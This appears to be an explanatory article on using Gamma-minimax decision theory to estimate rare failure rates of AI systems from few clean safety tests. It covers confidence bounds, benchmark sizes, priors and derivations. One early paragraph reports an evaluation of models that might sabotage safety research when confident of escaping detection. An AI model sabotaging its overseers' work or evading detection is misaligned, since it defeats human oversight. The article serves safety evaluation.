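# Gamma-minimax estimation of rare AI failure rates from vague prior knowledge

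## Rare failures and what a small number of safety tests can show

Gamma-minimax estimation is a method from statistical decision theory for estimating an unknown quantity from vague prior knowledge. It starts with a set of probability distributions over the quantity's possible values, rather than the single distribution used in a standard Bayesian analysis. This set is written Γ (capital gamma) and might contain, for example, every distribution with an average of 1%. The method then selects the estimation rule whose worst expected loss over the set is smallest. Here, the unknown quantity is the rate at which an AI system does something dangerous, such as sabotaging its users' work or giving real help with a weapon. Developers and public institutes test for such behaviour before release, but they often run few tests and often find no failures.

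A typical example comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models of the 2025 generation in simulations where they worked as research assistants inside an AI company and had opportunities to sabotage safety research. They found no instance of sabotage. An automated grader flagged some transcripts, but human reviewers read a subset of these and judged all the ones they read to be false alarms. The team calls the result "initial evidence" and notes that the tests covered few kinds of scenario and that a model might sabotage only where it was confident of escaping detection. Even without these limitations, we would still need to ask how high the failure rate could be, given that no failures were observed.

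### From no failures to an upper bound

Take n trials, each of which either ends in the dangerous behaviour (a failure) or does not. The failure rate, θ, is the probability that a single trial ends in failure. If θ is the same in every trial and no outcome influences another, the number of failures x follows the binomial distribution:

P(x | θ) = C(n, x) · θ^x · (1 − θ)^(n − x),

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose which x of the n trials fail. AI tests strain these assumptions, since prompts come in related families and judges make mistakes, but almost every calculation in the field starts here.

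θ belongs to a model under particular conditions. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a change in the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model or the sampling protocol changes the rate without any change to the model. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, give a small demonstration. They sampled answers from one model to one fixed prompt, and got no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 (temperature sets how random the model's word choice is) and four at a temperature of 1.0.

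The obvious estimate of θ is the observed share of failures, x/n, which is also the maximum-likelihood estimate (the value of θ that makes the observed data most probable). With no failures, it equals zero after ten trials or ten thousand, so it ignores the only thing the evaluator has learned, which is how many trials passed without a failure. Multiplying it by the damage a failure would do gives an expected damage of zero. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites earlier work in reliability engineering that rejects the zero estimate for risk-averse decisions for this reason.

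Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, use the term "clean sheet" for an all-zero record in tests of dangerous capabilities, and the term suits any test result with x = 0. The binomial formula then shrinks to

P(clean sheet | θ) = (1 − θ)^n.

A system that fails 5% of the time has a 0.6% chance of completing 100 trials without a failure, so an evaluator who sees no failures in 100 trials can largely rule out that rate. The chance is 36.6% for a system that fails 1% of the time and 90.5% for one that fails once in 1,000 trials, so the same result doesn't rule out either of those rates.

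To turn this into a bound, fix a level of surprise, conventionally 5%, and keep every rate under which a clean sheet is at least that probable. The largest rate that survives, U, solves (1 − U)^n = 0.05, so

U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 100 this gives 2.95%, the exact one-sided 95% upper confidence bound. It is the zero-failure case of an interval that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − U) = ln 0.05 = −2.996, and ln(1 − U) is close to −U when U is small, so U is roughly 3/n. This approximation is called the "rule of three", and for 100 clean trials it gives 3%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons, many of whom were then claiming no deaths, or even no complications, in their series of endoscopic operations. Nazeri and colleagues use the two-sided version of the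 exact bound, which splits the allowance for error between the two ends of the interval. At 95% confidence, this raises the bound for 100 clean trials to 3.62%.

The 95% describes the procedure. An evaluator who always reports bounds of this kind will report one below the true rate at most 5% of the time, whatever the true rate is. This does not mean that a particular system that passed its 100 trials has a 95% probability of failing less than 2.95% of the time, because the binomial model gives only the probability of the data given θ, not of θ given the data.

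### The size of current test suites

Kaur applied this arithmetic to eight widely used evaluation suites, assuming the same failure rates for all of them. The calculation differs between suites only in the number of prompts. The table shows recomputed results for five of the suites, along with the 100-trial example.

| Suite | Trials | Chance of a clean sheet if θ = 1 in 1,000 | Chance of a clean sheet if θ = 1 in 100 | Exact 95% upper bound after a clean sheet |
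|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 100 | 90.5% | 36.6% | 2.95% |
| XSTest | 250 | 77.9% | 8.1% | 1.19% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 73.1% | 4.3% | 0.95% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 67.0% | 1.8% | 0.75% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 59.4% | 0.5% | 0.57% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | 12.2% | below 0.1% | 0.14% |

An evaluator who accepts every system that shows no failures in testing would therefore pass a system with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 more often than not on AdvBench, and nearly three times in four on StrongREJECT. If the limit for an acceptable rate is below 1 in 1,000, each of these passes is a false certification, meaning that the evaluator declares the rate acceptable when it is above the stated limit. The evaluator would need ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 = 2,994.2 trials, which rounds up to 2,995, to bring the chance of passing such a system below 5%. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained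 Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* reaches the same number for software that reads financial documents.

 
That 2026 paper attaches the condition that belongs to every figure in the table, namely that the trials are independent.

Seven of the eight suites in Kaur's audit have the 299 trials that the 5% standard requires at a failure rate of 1 in 100, so Kaur does not conclude that benchmarks are worthless. But the suites are too small for much rarer failures, which require 29,956 trials at a rate of 1 in 10,000 and 299,572 at 1 in 100,000. Comparing two models also takes more trials than bounding one model's failure rate. To detect a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% probability, an evaluator needs about 3,679 prompts per model, and the largest suite in the audit would detect it with 59.3% probability. The audit covers only the suites' sample sizes, not what they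 test. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless ones that measure whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, so a perfect score on either would be weak evidence about dangerous behaviour at any sample size.

Whether a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 justifies thousands of trials depends on how many people use the system. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that its models had more than one billion active users, according to CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*. If each user made one request of the kind under test, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce a million failures, and a rate of 1 in 100,000 would produce ten thousand. A run of 100 trials would show no failures 90.5% of the time at the higher rate and 99.9% of the time at the lower one, so its results would do little to distinguish the two rates.

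More sampling is the direct remedy, but it requires a large number of samples. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error a tenth that size takes about ten million samples. They reduced the number needed for grade-school mathematics problems, where a few features of the question accounted for most of the errors. Their method learns which inputs tend to produce failures, samples those more heavily, and corrects for the imbalance afterwards. In the best case this cut the number of model runs by a factor of 156. But a batch with no failures leaves the sampling scheme unchanged, and the team left out combinations of model and problem in which failures were too rare to study. Nazeri and colleagues search a model's possible answers for harmful ones and add up their probabilities, which gives a guaranteed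 lower bound on the harm rate. This bound can show that a system is unsafe, but it doesn't limit how high the rate could be.

### Why an estimate needs a prior

The 59.4% for AdvBench is the chance of seeing no failures if the rate is 1 in 1,000. A decision-maker wants to infer the rate from the test result, and for that the evaluator needs some view of which rates were plausible beforehand. In the simplest case, the rate is either 1% or 0.5%, with even odds. After 100 trials without a failure, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on the higher rate by (0.99/0.995)^100 = 0.60, and its probability drops from 50% to about 38%. If the candidates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the factor is 0.95 and the probability drops from 50% to about 49%. The rarer the failure, the less 100 trials without one change the evaluator's initial view.

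In general, the starting view is a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates held before the trials. The usual choice for pass/fail data is the Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to θ^(a − 1) · (1 − θ)^(b − 1) for two positive numbers a and b. Its mean is a/(a + b). Multiplying this density by the binomial probability of the data only changes the exponents, so x failures in n trials turn a Beta(a, b) prior into a Beta(a + x, b + n − x) posterior, the updated distribution. One can think of a as the number of failures in a + b imaginary earlier trials, though neither number has to be whole.

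To get from a distribution to one reported number, the evaluator also needs a loss, the cost of giving one estimate when the true rate is another. Under squared-error loss, the cost of reporting d when the truth is θ is (d − θ)². Averaged over the posterior, this equals the posterior variance plus the squared distance between d and the posterior mean. No choice of d affects the variance, so the best report is the posterior mean, the average failure rate after updating:

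(a + x) / (a + b + n).

This is the Bayes estimator that *Statistical analysis of event classification in experimental data* (2023) gives for binomial data. Squared error penalizes overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally, which is a questionable way to weigh safety errors, but it keeps the mathematics simple.

Three evaluators might see the same 100 trials without a failure and have the same prior mean of 1%, but differ in how firmly they hold it. The first has records of an earlier model that failed ten times in 1,000 comparable trials, believes the new model is much the same, and adopts Beta(10, 990). The second has seen one failure in 100 trials and adopts Beta(1, 99). The third thinks most models almost never fail this way and a few do so often, and adopts Beta(0.1, 9.9).

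| Prior (mean 1%) | Prior probability that θ is below 1 in 1,000 | Posterior mean after 100 clean trials | Posterior probability that θ is above 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 66% | 0.09% | 2% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 9% | 0.50% | 14% |
| Beta(10, 990) | under 1 in a million | 0.91% | 34% |

The estimates differ by a factor of ten only because the priors differ. With a Beta(a, b) prior whose mean is 1%, and s = a + b, the posterior mean after 100 trials without a failure is 1% × s/(s + 100). By varying s, an evaluator can obtain any value between zero and 1% while keeping a Beta prior with the agreed mean.

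Three common priors that claim to contain no information give different estimates after 100 clean trials. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), gives 0.98%, the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), gives 0.50%, and the Haldane prior, the limit of Beta(a, b) as a and b both go to zero, gives zero. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, pointed out this conflict and added that the uniform and Jeffreys priors put half their probability on rates above 50%, which nobody believes about a rare event.

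A prior with the right mean can still mislead. *Improved control of Dirichlet location and scale near the boundary* (2024) examines a Beta prior with a mean of 1 in 1,000 and a + b = 10. Even when the true rate was exactly 1 in 1,000, the posterior covered it only around 10% of the time. This happens because about 96% of the prior's probability lies below its mean, which is pulled up by a small chance of much higher rates. Tests that find no failures remove most of that upper tail and leave the posterior concentrated near zero. The same mechanism produces the 0.09% in the table, and the error is dangerous because it understates the failure rate.

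Winkler and colleagues argue against avoiding all this by reporting the 2.95% bound as if it were the estimate. Their example is Smith's newborn daughter, who was the first child to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after some 13,000 correct negatives. When they used the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate, the probability that she had the disorder was less than 2%. When they used their posterior mean instead, it was 5.3%. Using a cautious false-positive rate had made the diagnosis less cautious. They advise being candid instead of conservative, by stating everything one knows in a single prior and using the whole posterior.

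That works when the prior knowledge exists. In another of their examples, a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging, they fix the Beta prior with two judgements. The mean risk is 0.15%, based on the old agent's known risk, and there is a 95% chance that the new agent's risk is below 0.75%. The second judgement determines how concentrated the prior is around its mean, and an evaluator of a new AI system will find it the harder of the two to defend. Records from earlier models may support a mean failure rate of about 1%, or somewhere between 0.5% and 2%, and perhaps a rough limit on the variance, without justifying any particular prior distribution. The evaluator then needs a way to decide what to report after 100 trials without a failure, knowing only a range for the prior's mean or variance.

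## The Gamma-minimax rule and how it is solved

An evaluator who cannot settle on a single prior can still compare rules for turning test results into estimates. An estimation rule, written δ, specifies in advance the estimate to report after each possible result. For 100 trials, it is a list of 101 numbers, from δ(0), the estimate after no failures, to δ(100), the estimate after 100 failures. In Gamma-minimax estimation, the evaluator compares these rules before seeing any results, based on how large each rule's average error could be under the priors that remain plausible.

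### Risk, Bayes risk and the set Γ

The risk of a rule is its expected loss when the failure rate is θ:

R(θ, δ) = Σ P(x | θ) · L(θ, δ(x)),

where L is the loss and the sum runs over all possible numbers of failures x. Take the rule δ(x) = (x + 1)/200, which gives the posterior mean under the Beta(1, 99) prior. With squared-error loss, its risk is about 0.000025 when θ is 1%, which corresponds to a typical error of half a percentage point. When θ is 10%, the rule's average report is only 5.5% and its risk is 91 times as large. A rule that always reported 10% would have zero risk there and do badly almost everywhere else. Since no rule is best at every θ, the evaluator has to combine the risks at different failure rates somehow.

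The Bayes risk combines them by averaging over a prior π:

r(π, δ) = ∫ R(θ, δ) π(dθ).

The risk of the rule above is 0.000025 − 0.0025θ + 0.2475θ². When this is averaged over any prior with a mean of 1%, the first two terms cancel, so the Bayes risk is 0.2475 times the prior average of θ². Four priors with that mean give very different Bayes risks.

| Prior (mean 1%) | Bayes risk of δ(x) = (x + 1)/200 | Typical error (square root) |
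|---|---|---|
| Beta(10, 990) | 0.000027 | 0.5 percentage points |
| Beta(1, 99) | 0.000049 | 0.7 percentage points |
| Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 0.000248 | 1.6 percentage points |
| 99% on θ = 0, 1% on θ = 1 | 0.002475 | 5.0 percentage points |

The last row describes a system with a 99% chance of never failing and a 1% chance of always failing. No prior with a mean of 1% gives this rule a higher Bayes risk, because θ² never exceeds θ between 0 and 1, so the average of θ² cannot exceed 1%. An evaluator who adopts Beta(1, 99) expects a Bayes risk one-fiftieth as large.

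Γ is the set of all priors that fit the stated prior knowledge, such as all priors with a mean of 1%. The Gamma-minimax rule δ* is the rule that makes

max over π in Γ of r(π, δ)

as small as possible. (Strictly, the maximum is a supremum, since Γ may contain no single worst prior.) The minimum comes with a guarantee. Whichever prior in Γ turns out to describe the system, the rule's Bayes risk is no higher than this figure.

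If Γ contains one prior, there is nothing to maximise over and δ* is the ordinary Bayes rule. If Γ contains every prior, it includes those that put all their probability on a single failure rate. Because a Bayes risk is an average of the risks at each θ, it cannot exceed the largest of them, so the worst Bayes risk is the largest risk at any θ. The rule that minimises this is the minimax rule, which uses no prior knowledge. For 100 trials and squared error, the minimax rule is (x + 5)/110. If none of the trials fails, it gives an estimate of 4.5%, compared with 0.50% from the Bayes rule under the Beta(1, 99) prior.

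*Gamma-Minimax Wavelet Shrinkage with Three-Point Priors* (Vimalajeewa and Vidakovic, 2022) traces the method to Herbert Robbins, who proposed it in 1951, and to I. J. Good's 1952 paper on rational decisions. Statisticians worked out solutions for particular families of distributions in the 1970s. In the 1980s and 1990s the method became a branch of robust Bayesian analysis, the study of how far conclusions depend on the choice of prior. *Γ-Minimax* (Vidakovic, 2000) presents it as a compromise for cautious Bayesians between using a single prior and using the minimax rule. People seldom know enough to state a single prior exactly, but the minimax rule ignores what they do know. How good a compromise the method is depends on Γ. In the running example the two extremes differ by a factor of nine, and a loosely specified Γ can leave the evaluator close to the minimax end.

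### A game against an opponent who picks the prior

Statisticians usually analyse the problem as a game. In Vimalajeewa and Vidakovic's version, the statistician (Player II) chooses the rule, and an intelligent opponent (Player I) chooses the prior from Γ that is worst for the statistician. The opponent gains the amount that the statistician loses, r(π, δ).

If the opponent sees the rule before choosing a prior, the statistician can guarantee a Bayes risk no higher than the Gamma-minimax value. If the opponent must choose first, their best choice is the least favourable prior, which is the prior in Γ that gives the highest Bayes risk when the statistician responds with the best rule. The statistician's loss is at least as large in the first case as in the second, because seeing the other player's move can only help. When the two losses are equal, the game has a value and the order of moves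 makes no difference. *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) establishes this equality under a range of regularity conditions when the set of distributions is convex, which means that any mixture of two members is also a member.

A saddle point is a pair (π*, δ*) from which neither player gains by moving alone:

r(π, δ*) ≤ r(π*, δ*) ≤ r(π*, δ), for every π in Γ and every rule δ.

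The right-hand inequality states that δ* is the Bayes rule for π*. The left-hand one states that no other prior in Γ gives this rule a larger Bayes risk. The standard way to solve a Gamma-minimax problem is therefore to guess π*, work out its Bayes rule, and check the left-hand inequality. If it holds, then for any competing rule δ,

max over π in Γ of r(π, δ) ≥ r(π*, δ) ≥ r(π*, δ*) = max over π in Γ of r(π, δ*).

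The first step holds because π* belongs to Γ, the second because δ* is the best rule against π*, and the equality follows from the inequality just checked. So no rule has a smaller worst-case Bayes risk over Γ than δ*. The same inequality shows that π* is least favourable, because under any other prior in Γ the statistician could use δ* and have a Bayes risk of at most r(π*, δ*).

The minimax rule for 100 trials passes this check. It is the Bayes rule for the Beta(5, 5) prior, and its risk is 1/484 at every failure rate. Its Bayes risk is therefore the same under every prior, so the opponent cannot increase it by switching priors.

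### Two possible failure rates and one trial

A small game shows how prior knowledge changes the solution. Suppose a system is either sound, with a failure rate of zero, or faulty, with a failure rate of 19% (a figure chosen to keep the arithmetic simple). The evaluator runs one trial, and the loss is squared error. A failure proves that the system is faulty, so the evaluator should report 19%. The only remaining choice is the number d to report after a pass.

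If the system is sound, the trial always ends in a pass and the risk is d². If it is faulty, the trial ends in a pass 81% of the time, and the risk is 0.81 · (0.19 − d)². With p as the prior probability that the system is faulty, the Bayes risk is

r = (1 − p) · d² + p · 0.81 · (0.19 − d)².

The prior mean is m = 0.19p, and Bayes' rule gives the posterior mean after a pass:

d = 0.81m/(1 − m).

Suppose first that Γ contains every p from 0 to 1, and try even odds, a natural guess, as the worst prior. The Bayes rule for even odds gives an estimate of 8.5% after a pass and has a Bayes risk of 0.0081 under that prior. Its risk is 0.0072 for a sound system and 0.0089 for a faulty one, so even odds fails the check, because the opponent would switch to a prior that makes the system certainly faulty. The value of the game must still lie between 0.0081 and the rule's worst Bayes risk, 0.0089.

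The Gamma-minimax guess makes the two risks equal. At d = 9%, both are exactly 0.0081, so the opponent cannot gain by changing p. This d is also the Bayes rule for p = 10/19 (52.6%), which gives a prior mean of 10%. That prior and this rule therefore form a saddle point.

Suppose that records from earlier models support a prior mean of at most 1%. This limits the opponent to values of p no higher than 1/19, or 5.3%. The Bayes rule for p = 1/19 gives an estimate of 0.82% after a pass. Its risk is 0.00007 for a sound system and 0.027 for a faulty one, so the opponent does best by choosing the largest p allowed, which is 1/19, and the result is again a saddle point.

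| Priors in Γ | Least favourable probability of a faulty system | Report after a pass | Worst Bayes risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean at most 1% | 5.3% | 0.82% | 0.0015 |
| Mean at most 5% | 26.3% | 4.26% | 0.0060 |
| All priors | 52.6% | 9.00% | 0.0081 |

The tighter cap reduces the worst Bayes risk by more than four-fifths, but it offers little protection to an evaluator testing a faulty system. If a system with a true failure rate of 19% passes, the evaluator reports 0.82%. The guarantee covers the average over systems, and faulty systems are rare under every prior in Γ. The guarantee also depends on the cap being right. If the prior mean were 3%, the rule's Bayes risk would be 0.0043, nearly three times the guaranteed figure.

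When θ can take any value from 0 to 1, the opponent can choose among infinitely many priors with a mean of exactly 1%. If only two rates were possible, fixing the mean would leave only one prior.

### Generalised moment constraints

A cap on the mean belongs to a broad class of conditions that Qiu and Luedtke (2020), in *Adversarial Meta-Learning of Gamma-Minimax Estimators That Leverage Prior Knowledge*, use to define Γ. For a failure rate, each condition takes the form

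E_π[Φ(θ)] ≤ c,

where E_π denotes the average over the prior π, Φ is a function that the evaluator chooses, and c is a number. This is a generalised moment constraint, and Γ contains every prior that satisfies a finite list of them. An ordinary moment is the average of a power of θ, but Φ can be almost any function.

A mean of at most 1% corresponds to Φ(θ) = θ and c = 0.01. Adding a second constraint, with Φ(θ) = −θ and c = −0.01, requires the mean to be at least 1%, so the two together fix it at exactly 1%. A range such as 0.5% to 2% can also be written as two constraints.

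The variance equals the average of θ² minus the square of the mean, and the squared mean is not an average over the prior. If the mean is fixed at μ, however, capping the variance at v is the same as capping the average of θ² at v + μ². With a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of at most 1%, the average of θ² can be at most 0.0002. Beta(1, 99) and Beta(10, 990) satisfy this limit, but Beta(0.1, 9.9) does not. If the mean can vary, a cap on the variance no longer has the required form, because it can allow two priors and exclude a mixture of them. For example, two priors that each put all their probability on a different rate have zero variance, but a mixture of them has positive variance.

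The probability of an interval fits this form if Φ(θ) is 1 inside the interval and 0 outside, because the average of Φ(θ) is then that probability. Winkler, Smith and Fryback's two judgements about the new contrast agent also fit, since one is a mean and the other is the probability of an interval. Γ would contain every prior that satisfies both judgements, including priors with very different shapes, instead of a single Beta prior. Statements about a prior's shape, such as "the prior has a single peak" or "the prior is a Beta distribution", cannot be written as a short list of averages.

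These constraints also make the saddle-point check manageable. We cannot check every prior in Γ one by one, but with a cap on the mean we only need to find a straight line α + βθ, with β ≥ 0, that lies on or above the rule's risk at every θ. The Bayes risk under any prior with a mean of at most μ is then at most α + βμ. If π* has mean μ and puts all its probability where the line touches the risk, the Bayes risk under π* equals this bound, and no prior in Γ gives a higher Bayes risk. For the rule (x + 1)/200, the line 0.000025 + 0.245θ touches the risk at θ = 0 and θ = 1, which confirms the figure of 0.002475 for the last prior in the earlier table. With more constraints, a weighted sum of the functions Φ replaces the line.

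In the most convenient case, the risk coincides with the line everywhere. Grünwald and Dawid give a short proof of this type for forecasting. A forecaster assigns probabilities q(x) to the possible outcomes and loses −log q(x) when x occurs, knowing only that some quantity t(x) has an average of τ. They consider the forecast

p*(x) = exp(α₀ + α · t(x)),

with constants that make the probabilities sum to one and give t(x) the right average. Its loss is −α₀ − α · t(x), so its expected loss is −α₀ − ατ under every distribution that satisfies the constraint. The opponent cannot raise this loss by choosing another distribution. If the opponent chooses p* itself, no other forecast has a smaller expected loss, so the pair is a saddle point.

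An equaliser rule has the same expected loss under every distribution in the set. When the prior mean of the failure rate θ is known, any rule whose risk is linear in θ is an equaliser rule, and this leads to the exact solution for pass/fail trials. Qiu and Luedtke note that outside such cases, deriving a Gamma-minimax rule by hand is usually intractable even in simple models, so they compute it with algorithms.

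### A prior that nobody believes

The main philosophical objection to the method is that it makes the evaluator act on a prior that may be absurd. For 100 trials, the minimax rule is the Bayes rule for the least favourable prior, Beta(5, 5), which puts half its probability on failure rates above 50%. For 400 trials, the least favourable prior is Beta(10, 10). Planning 300 more trials should not change anyone's opinion of an AI system, so this prior can hardly represent an opinion.

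Defenders reply that the least favourable prior serves to choose a rule and that nobody has to believe it, because the guarantee holds for every prior in Γ, including those the evaluator finds plausible. Grünwald and Dawid likewise regard the decision-maker's strategy as the more interesting half of the solution.

Vimalajeewa and Vidakovic's work on removing noise from signals gives this reply some support. They split a signal into components called wavelet coefficients, each of which lies between −m and m, and consider priors that put a fixed probability on a coefficient being exactly zero. If that probability is 80% and m is at most about 2.6 times the standard deviation of the noise, the least favourable prior divides the other 20% equally between −m and m. The resulting rule is smooth and reasonable, even though nobody thinks real signals contain only three values. It nearly removes small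 values, which are mostly noise, and keeps large ones within the known range. With m = 2 and a noise standard deviation of 1, for example, it reduces an observed value of 1 to 0.22 and an observed value of 3 to 1.74.

The reply is weaker when the rule itself looks wrong, because whatever the evaluator believes, they report the number that someone who believed π* would report. After 100 clean trials the minimax rule gives 4.5%, which is above the 95% upper confidence bound of 2.95%. The fault is that Γ admits priors the evaluator would reject at once. An absurd least favourable prior is therefore a reason to look for knowledge that would exclude it, such as a cap on the mean. In the two-rate game, a cap of 1% lowered the least favourable prior's probability of a faulty system from 52.6% to 5.3%, which an evaluator might believe. The new constraint needs its own justification, though, because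 otherwise the evaluator could keep adding constraints until the rule gave the estimate they already wanted.

Grünwald and Dawid, who neither advocate nor criticise the approach, warn that it can also conflict with Bayesian updating. The Gamma-minimax rule sets a report for every possible test result and protects against the worst prior for the whole set. An evaluator who has already seen no failures, and looks for the worst prior given that result, may arrive at a different estimate.

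## Estimating the rate when only the prior mean is known

Suppose an evaluator's records support a prior mean μ for the failure rate and nothing more, so that Γ contains every prior with that mean. For pass/fail trials and squared-error loss, the Gamma-minimax rule then has a short exact formula:

δ*(x) = (x + μ√n)/(n + √n).

With 100 trials and a prior mean of 1%, the estimator is (x + 0.1)/110, which gives an estimate of only 0.09% when no failures are observed. The derivation explains both the √n and the low estimate.

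### Deriving the rule

Consider the rules of the form δ(x) = (x + a)/(n + s). Each one adds s imaginary trials, with a failures among them, to the real results. When the true rate is θ, the average estimate is (nθ + a)/(n + s), which differs from θ by (a − sθ)/(n + s). The variance of the estimate is nθ(1 − θ)/(n + s)². The risk under squared error is the variance plus the square of the average error:

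R(θ, δ) = [nθ(1 − θ) + (a − sθ)²]/(n + s)²
= [a² + (n − 2as)θ + (s² − n)θ²]/(n + s)².

This quadratic is a textbook result. Lund University's lecture notes *Minimax Estimation* and Nguyen, Pal and Dang's *A Revisit to Point Estimation Through the Empirical Bayes Method* (2026) both derive it.

The prior mean fixes the average of θ but not the average of θ², so the θ² term is the only part of the Bayes risk that the opponent can change. If s² is greater than n, the opponent raises the Bayes risk by spreading the prior out. This is what happened to the rule (x + 1)/200, where s = 100 and the worst prior put all its probability on rates of 0 and 1. If s² is less than n, the opponent does best by putting all the probability on μ itself. Setting s = √n removes the term, and the Bayes risk becomes

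[a² + (n − 2a√n)μ]/(n + √n)²

under every prior with mean μ. This is smallest when a = μ√n, which gives the rule δ*. Its risk at each failure rate is

R(θ, δ*) = [μ² + (1 − 2μ)θ]/(1 + √n)²,

and averaging over any prior with mean μ gives a Bayes risk of μ(1 − μ)/(1 + √n)².

So far we have shown only that δ* is the best of the rules with s = √n. The saddle-point check compares it with all other rules. The rule δ* is the posterior mean under the prior Beta(μ√n, (1 − μ)√n), so no rule has a smaller Bayes risk against that prior. The prior has mean μ, so it belongs to Γ. Since δ* has the same Bayes risk under every prior in Γ, no other prior in Γ can raise that risk. The rule and the prior therefore form a saddle point, so δ* is Gamma-minimax and the Beta prior is least favourable.

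The value √n also comes out of the opponent's side of the game. If the opponent chooses a Beta prior with mean μ and a + b = s, and the statistician responds with the posterior mean, the Bayes risk is

μ(1 − μ)/(n + 1 + s + n/s).

The Bayes risk is largest at s = √n, where the sum s + n/s is smallest. When s is large, all systems have nearly the same failure rate, which the statistician knows before testing. When s is small, nearly every system either almost never fails or fails very often, and a few trials show which. For 100 trials and a prior mean of 1%, the Bayes risk is 0.000049 at both s = 1 and s = 100, but 0.000082 at s = 10.

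Other priors can be just as unfavourable as this Beta prior. The Lund notes and Hoff's *Minimax estimation* (2013) both point out that the Bayes rule for n trials depends on the prior only through its first n + 1 moments. Any prior that shares its first 101 moments with Beta(0.1, 9.9) therefore gives the same rule for 100 trials.

Results of this kind are decades old. *Minimax Estimation of a Random Probability Whose First N Moments are Known* (Skibinsky, 1968) gave an explicit solution for N trials and N known moments. When N is 1, this is the single-trial problem with a known mean. *Gamma-minimax estimation of a binomial probability under squared error loss* (Rummel and Lehn, 1987) studied the pass/fail case. *Gamma-minimax estimators for the parameters of a multinomial distribution* (Chen, Eichenauer-Herrmann and Lehn, 1988) treated trials with more than two possible outcomes and priors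 with a bounded mean.

Qiu and Luedtke prove a slightly more general version, in which each trial produces a score between 0 and 1, such as a grader's rating of how harmful an answer is, and the evaluator estimates the average score. Among all distributions of such scores with average θ, the pass/fail distribution has the largest variance, θ(1 − θ). Graded scores therefore cannot raise the risk above the pass/fail figure, and the same rule remains Gamma-minimax, with the total score in place of x.

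### The ordinary minimax rule

An evaluator with no prior knowledge faces an opponent who can also choose the mean. The risk then has to be the same at every θ, so the θ term must vanish along with the θ² term. This requires s = √n and 2as = n, so a = √n/2, and the rule is

(x + √n/2)/(n + √n).

This is the formula for δ* with μ = 1/2. The estimator's risk is 1/(4(1 + √n)²) at every failure rate. For 100 trials, this equals the 1/484 found earlier.

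That constant risk is a disadvantage when failures are rare. The observed share x/n has risk θ(1 − θ)/n, which is largest at θ = 50% and small near zero. For 100 trials, the minimax rule has a lower risk than x/n only when the true rate is between 29% and 71%. When the true rate is 1%, its risk is 21 times that of x/n. Hoff notes that this range narrows with more trials, and Braess and Dette (2004), in *The asymptotic minimax risk for the estimation of constrained binomial and multinomial probabilities*, add that it shrinks to the single point 50%. With 10,000 trials, the range is 43% to 57%.

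When the prior mean is known to be 1%, the gamma-minimax rule improves on x/n at more plausible failure rates than it would without that knowledge. The rule is then (x + 0.1)/110, and its risk is lower than that of x/n whenever the true rate is between 0.04% and 19%.

### When the mean lies in a range

Records from earlier models are more likely to support a range of prior means than an exact figure. The risk of δ* is linear in θ, with slope (1 − 2μ)/(1 + √n)². If μ is below one half, the slope is positive, so the Bayes risk of δ* rises with the prior mean.

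Suppose the evaluator knows that the mean lies between a lower end and an upper end, both below one half, and uses δ* with μ equal to the upper end. The opponent then does best by choosing a prior with this mean. The Beta prior that produced the rule has this mean, so the rule and this prior are again a saddle point. The lower end does not affect the rule or its guarantee, so both are the same whether the mean is known to be exactly 1%, at most 1%, or between 0.5% and 1%. For a range from 0.5% to 2%, the rule is (x + 0.2)/110, and its largest Bayes risk is 0.000162.

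If the range includes one half, the opponent chooses a mean of one half and the solution is the ordinary minimax rule. If the whole range lies above one half, the line slopes downwards, so the opponent chooses the lower end. *Gamma-minimax estimators in the exponential family* (Chen, Hofmann and colleagues, 1991) proves more generally that, for a class of models that includes pass/fail trials, there is always a Gamma-minimax rule that is linear in the data when the prior's first two moments lie within given bounds.

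A cap on the prior mean is a much weaker statement than a cap on the failure rate itself, because it allows some systems to fail very often. Braess and Dette's results show that if the rate is certain to be at most b, where b is at most one half, the smallest achievable maximum risk in a long test is close to b(1 − b)/n. The Gamma-minimax risk for a prior mean of at most b is close to the same figure, so capping the rate itself makes almost no difference to the risk in a long test. It makes a large difference in a short one. An evaluator who was certain that the rate was at most 1% could report 0.5% without running any trials and never have a squared error above 0.000025, while the Gamma-minimax risk for a prior mean of at most 1% is 0.000082 even after 100 trials.

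### The estimates after 100 trials

The table compares the estimates from 100 trials with the exact 95% upper bound.

| Method | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed share, x/n | 0% | 1.00% | 2.00% |
| Gamma-minimax, mean at most 1% | 0.09% | 1.00% | 1.91% |
| Gamma-minimax, mean at most 2% | 0.18% | 1.09% | 2.00% |
| Ordinary minimax | 4.5% | 5.5% | 6.4% |
| Exact 95% upper bound | 2.95% | 4.66% | 6.16% |

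The Gamma-minimax estimates are close to the observed share because the rule is a weighted average,

δ*(x) = (μ + √n · x/n)/(1 + √n),

which for 100 trials gives the prior mean one-eleventh of the weight. After a clean sheet the observed share is zero, so the estimate is one-eleventh of 1%. A single failure raises it elevenfold, so the result depends heavily on whether the grader judged one transcript correctly.

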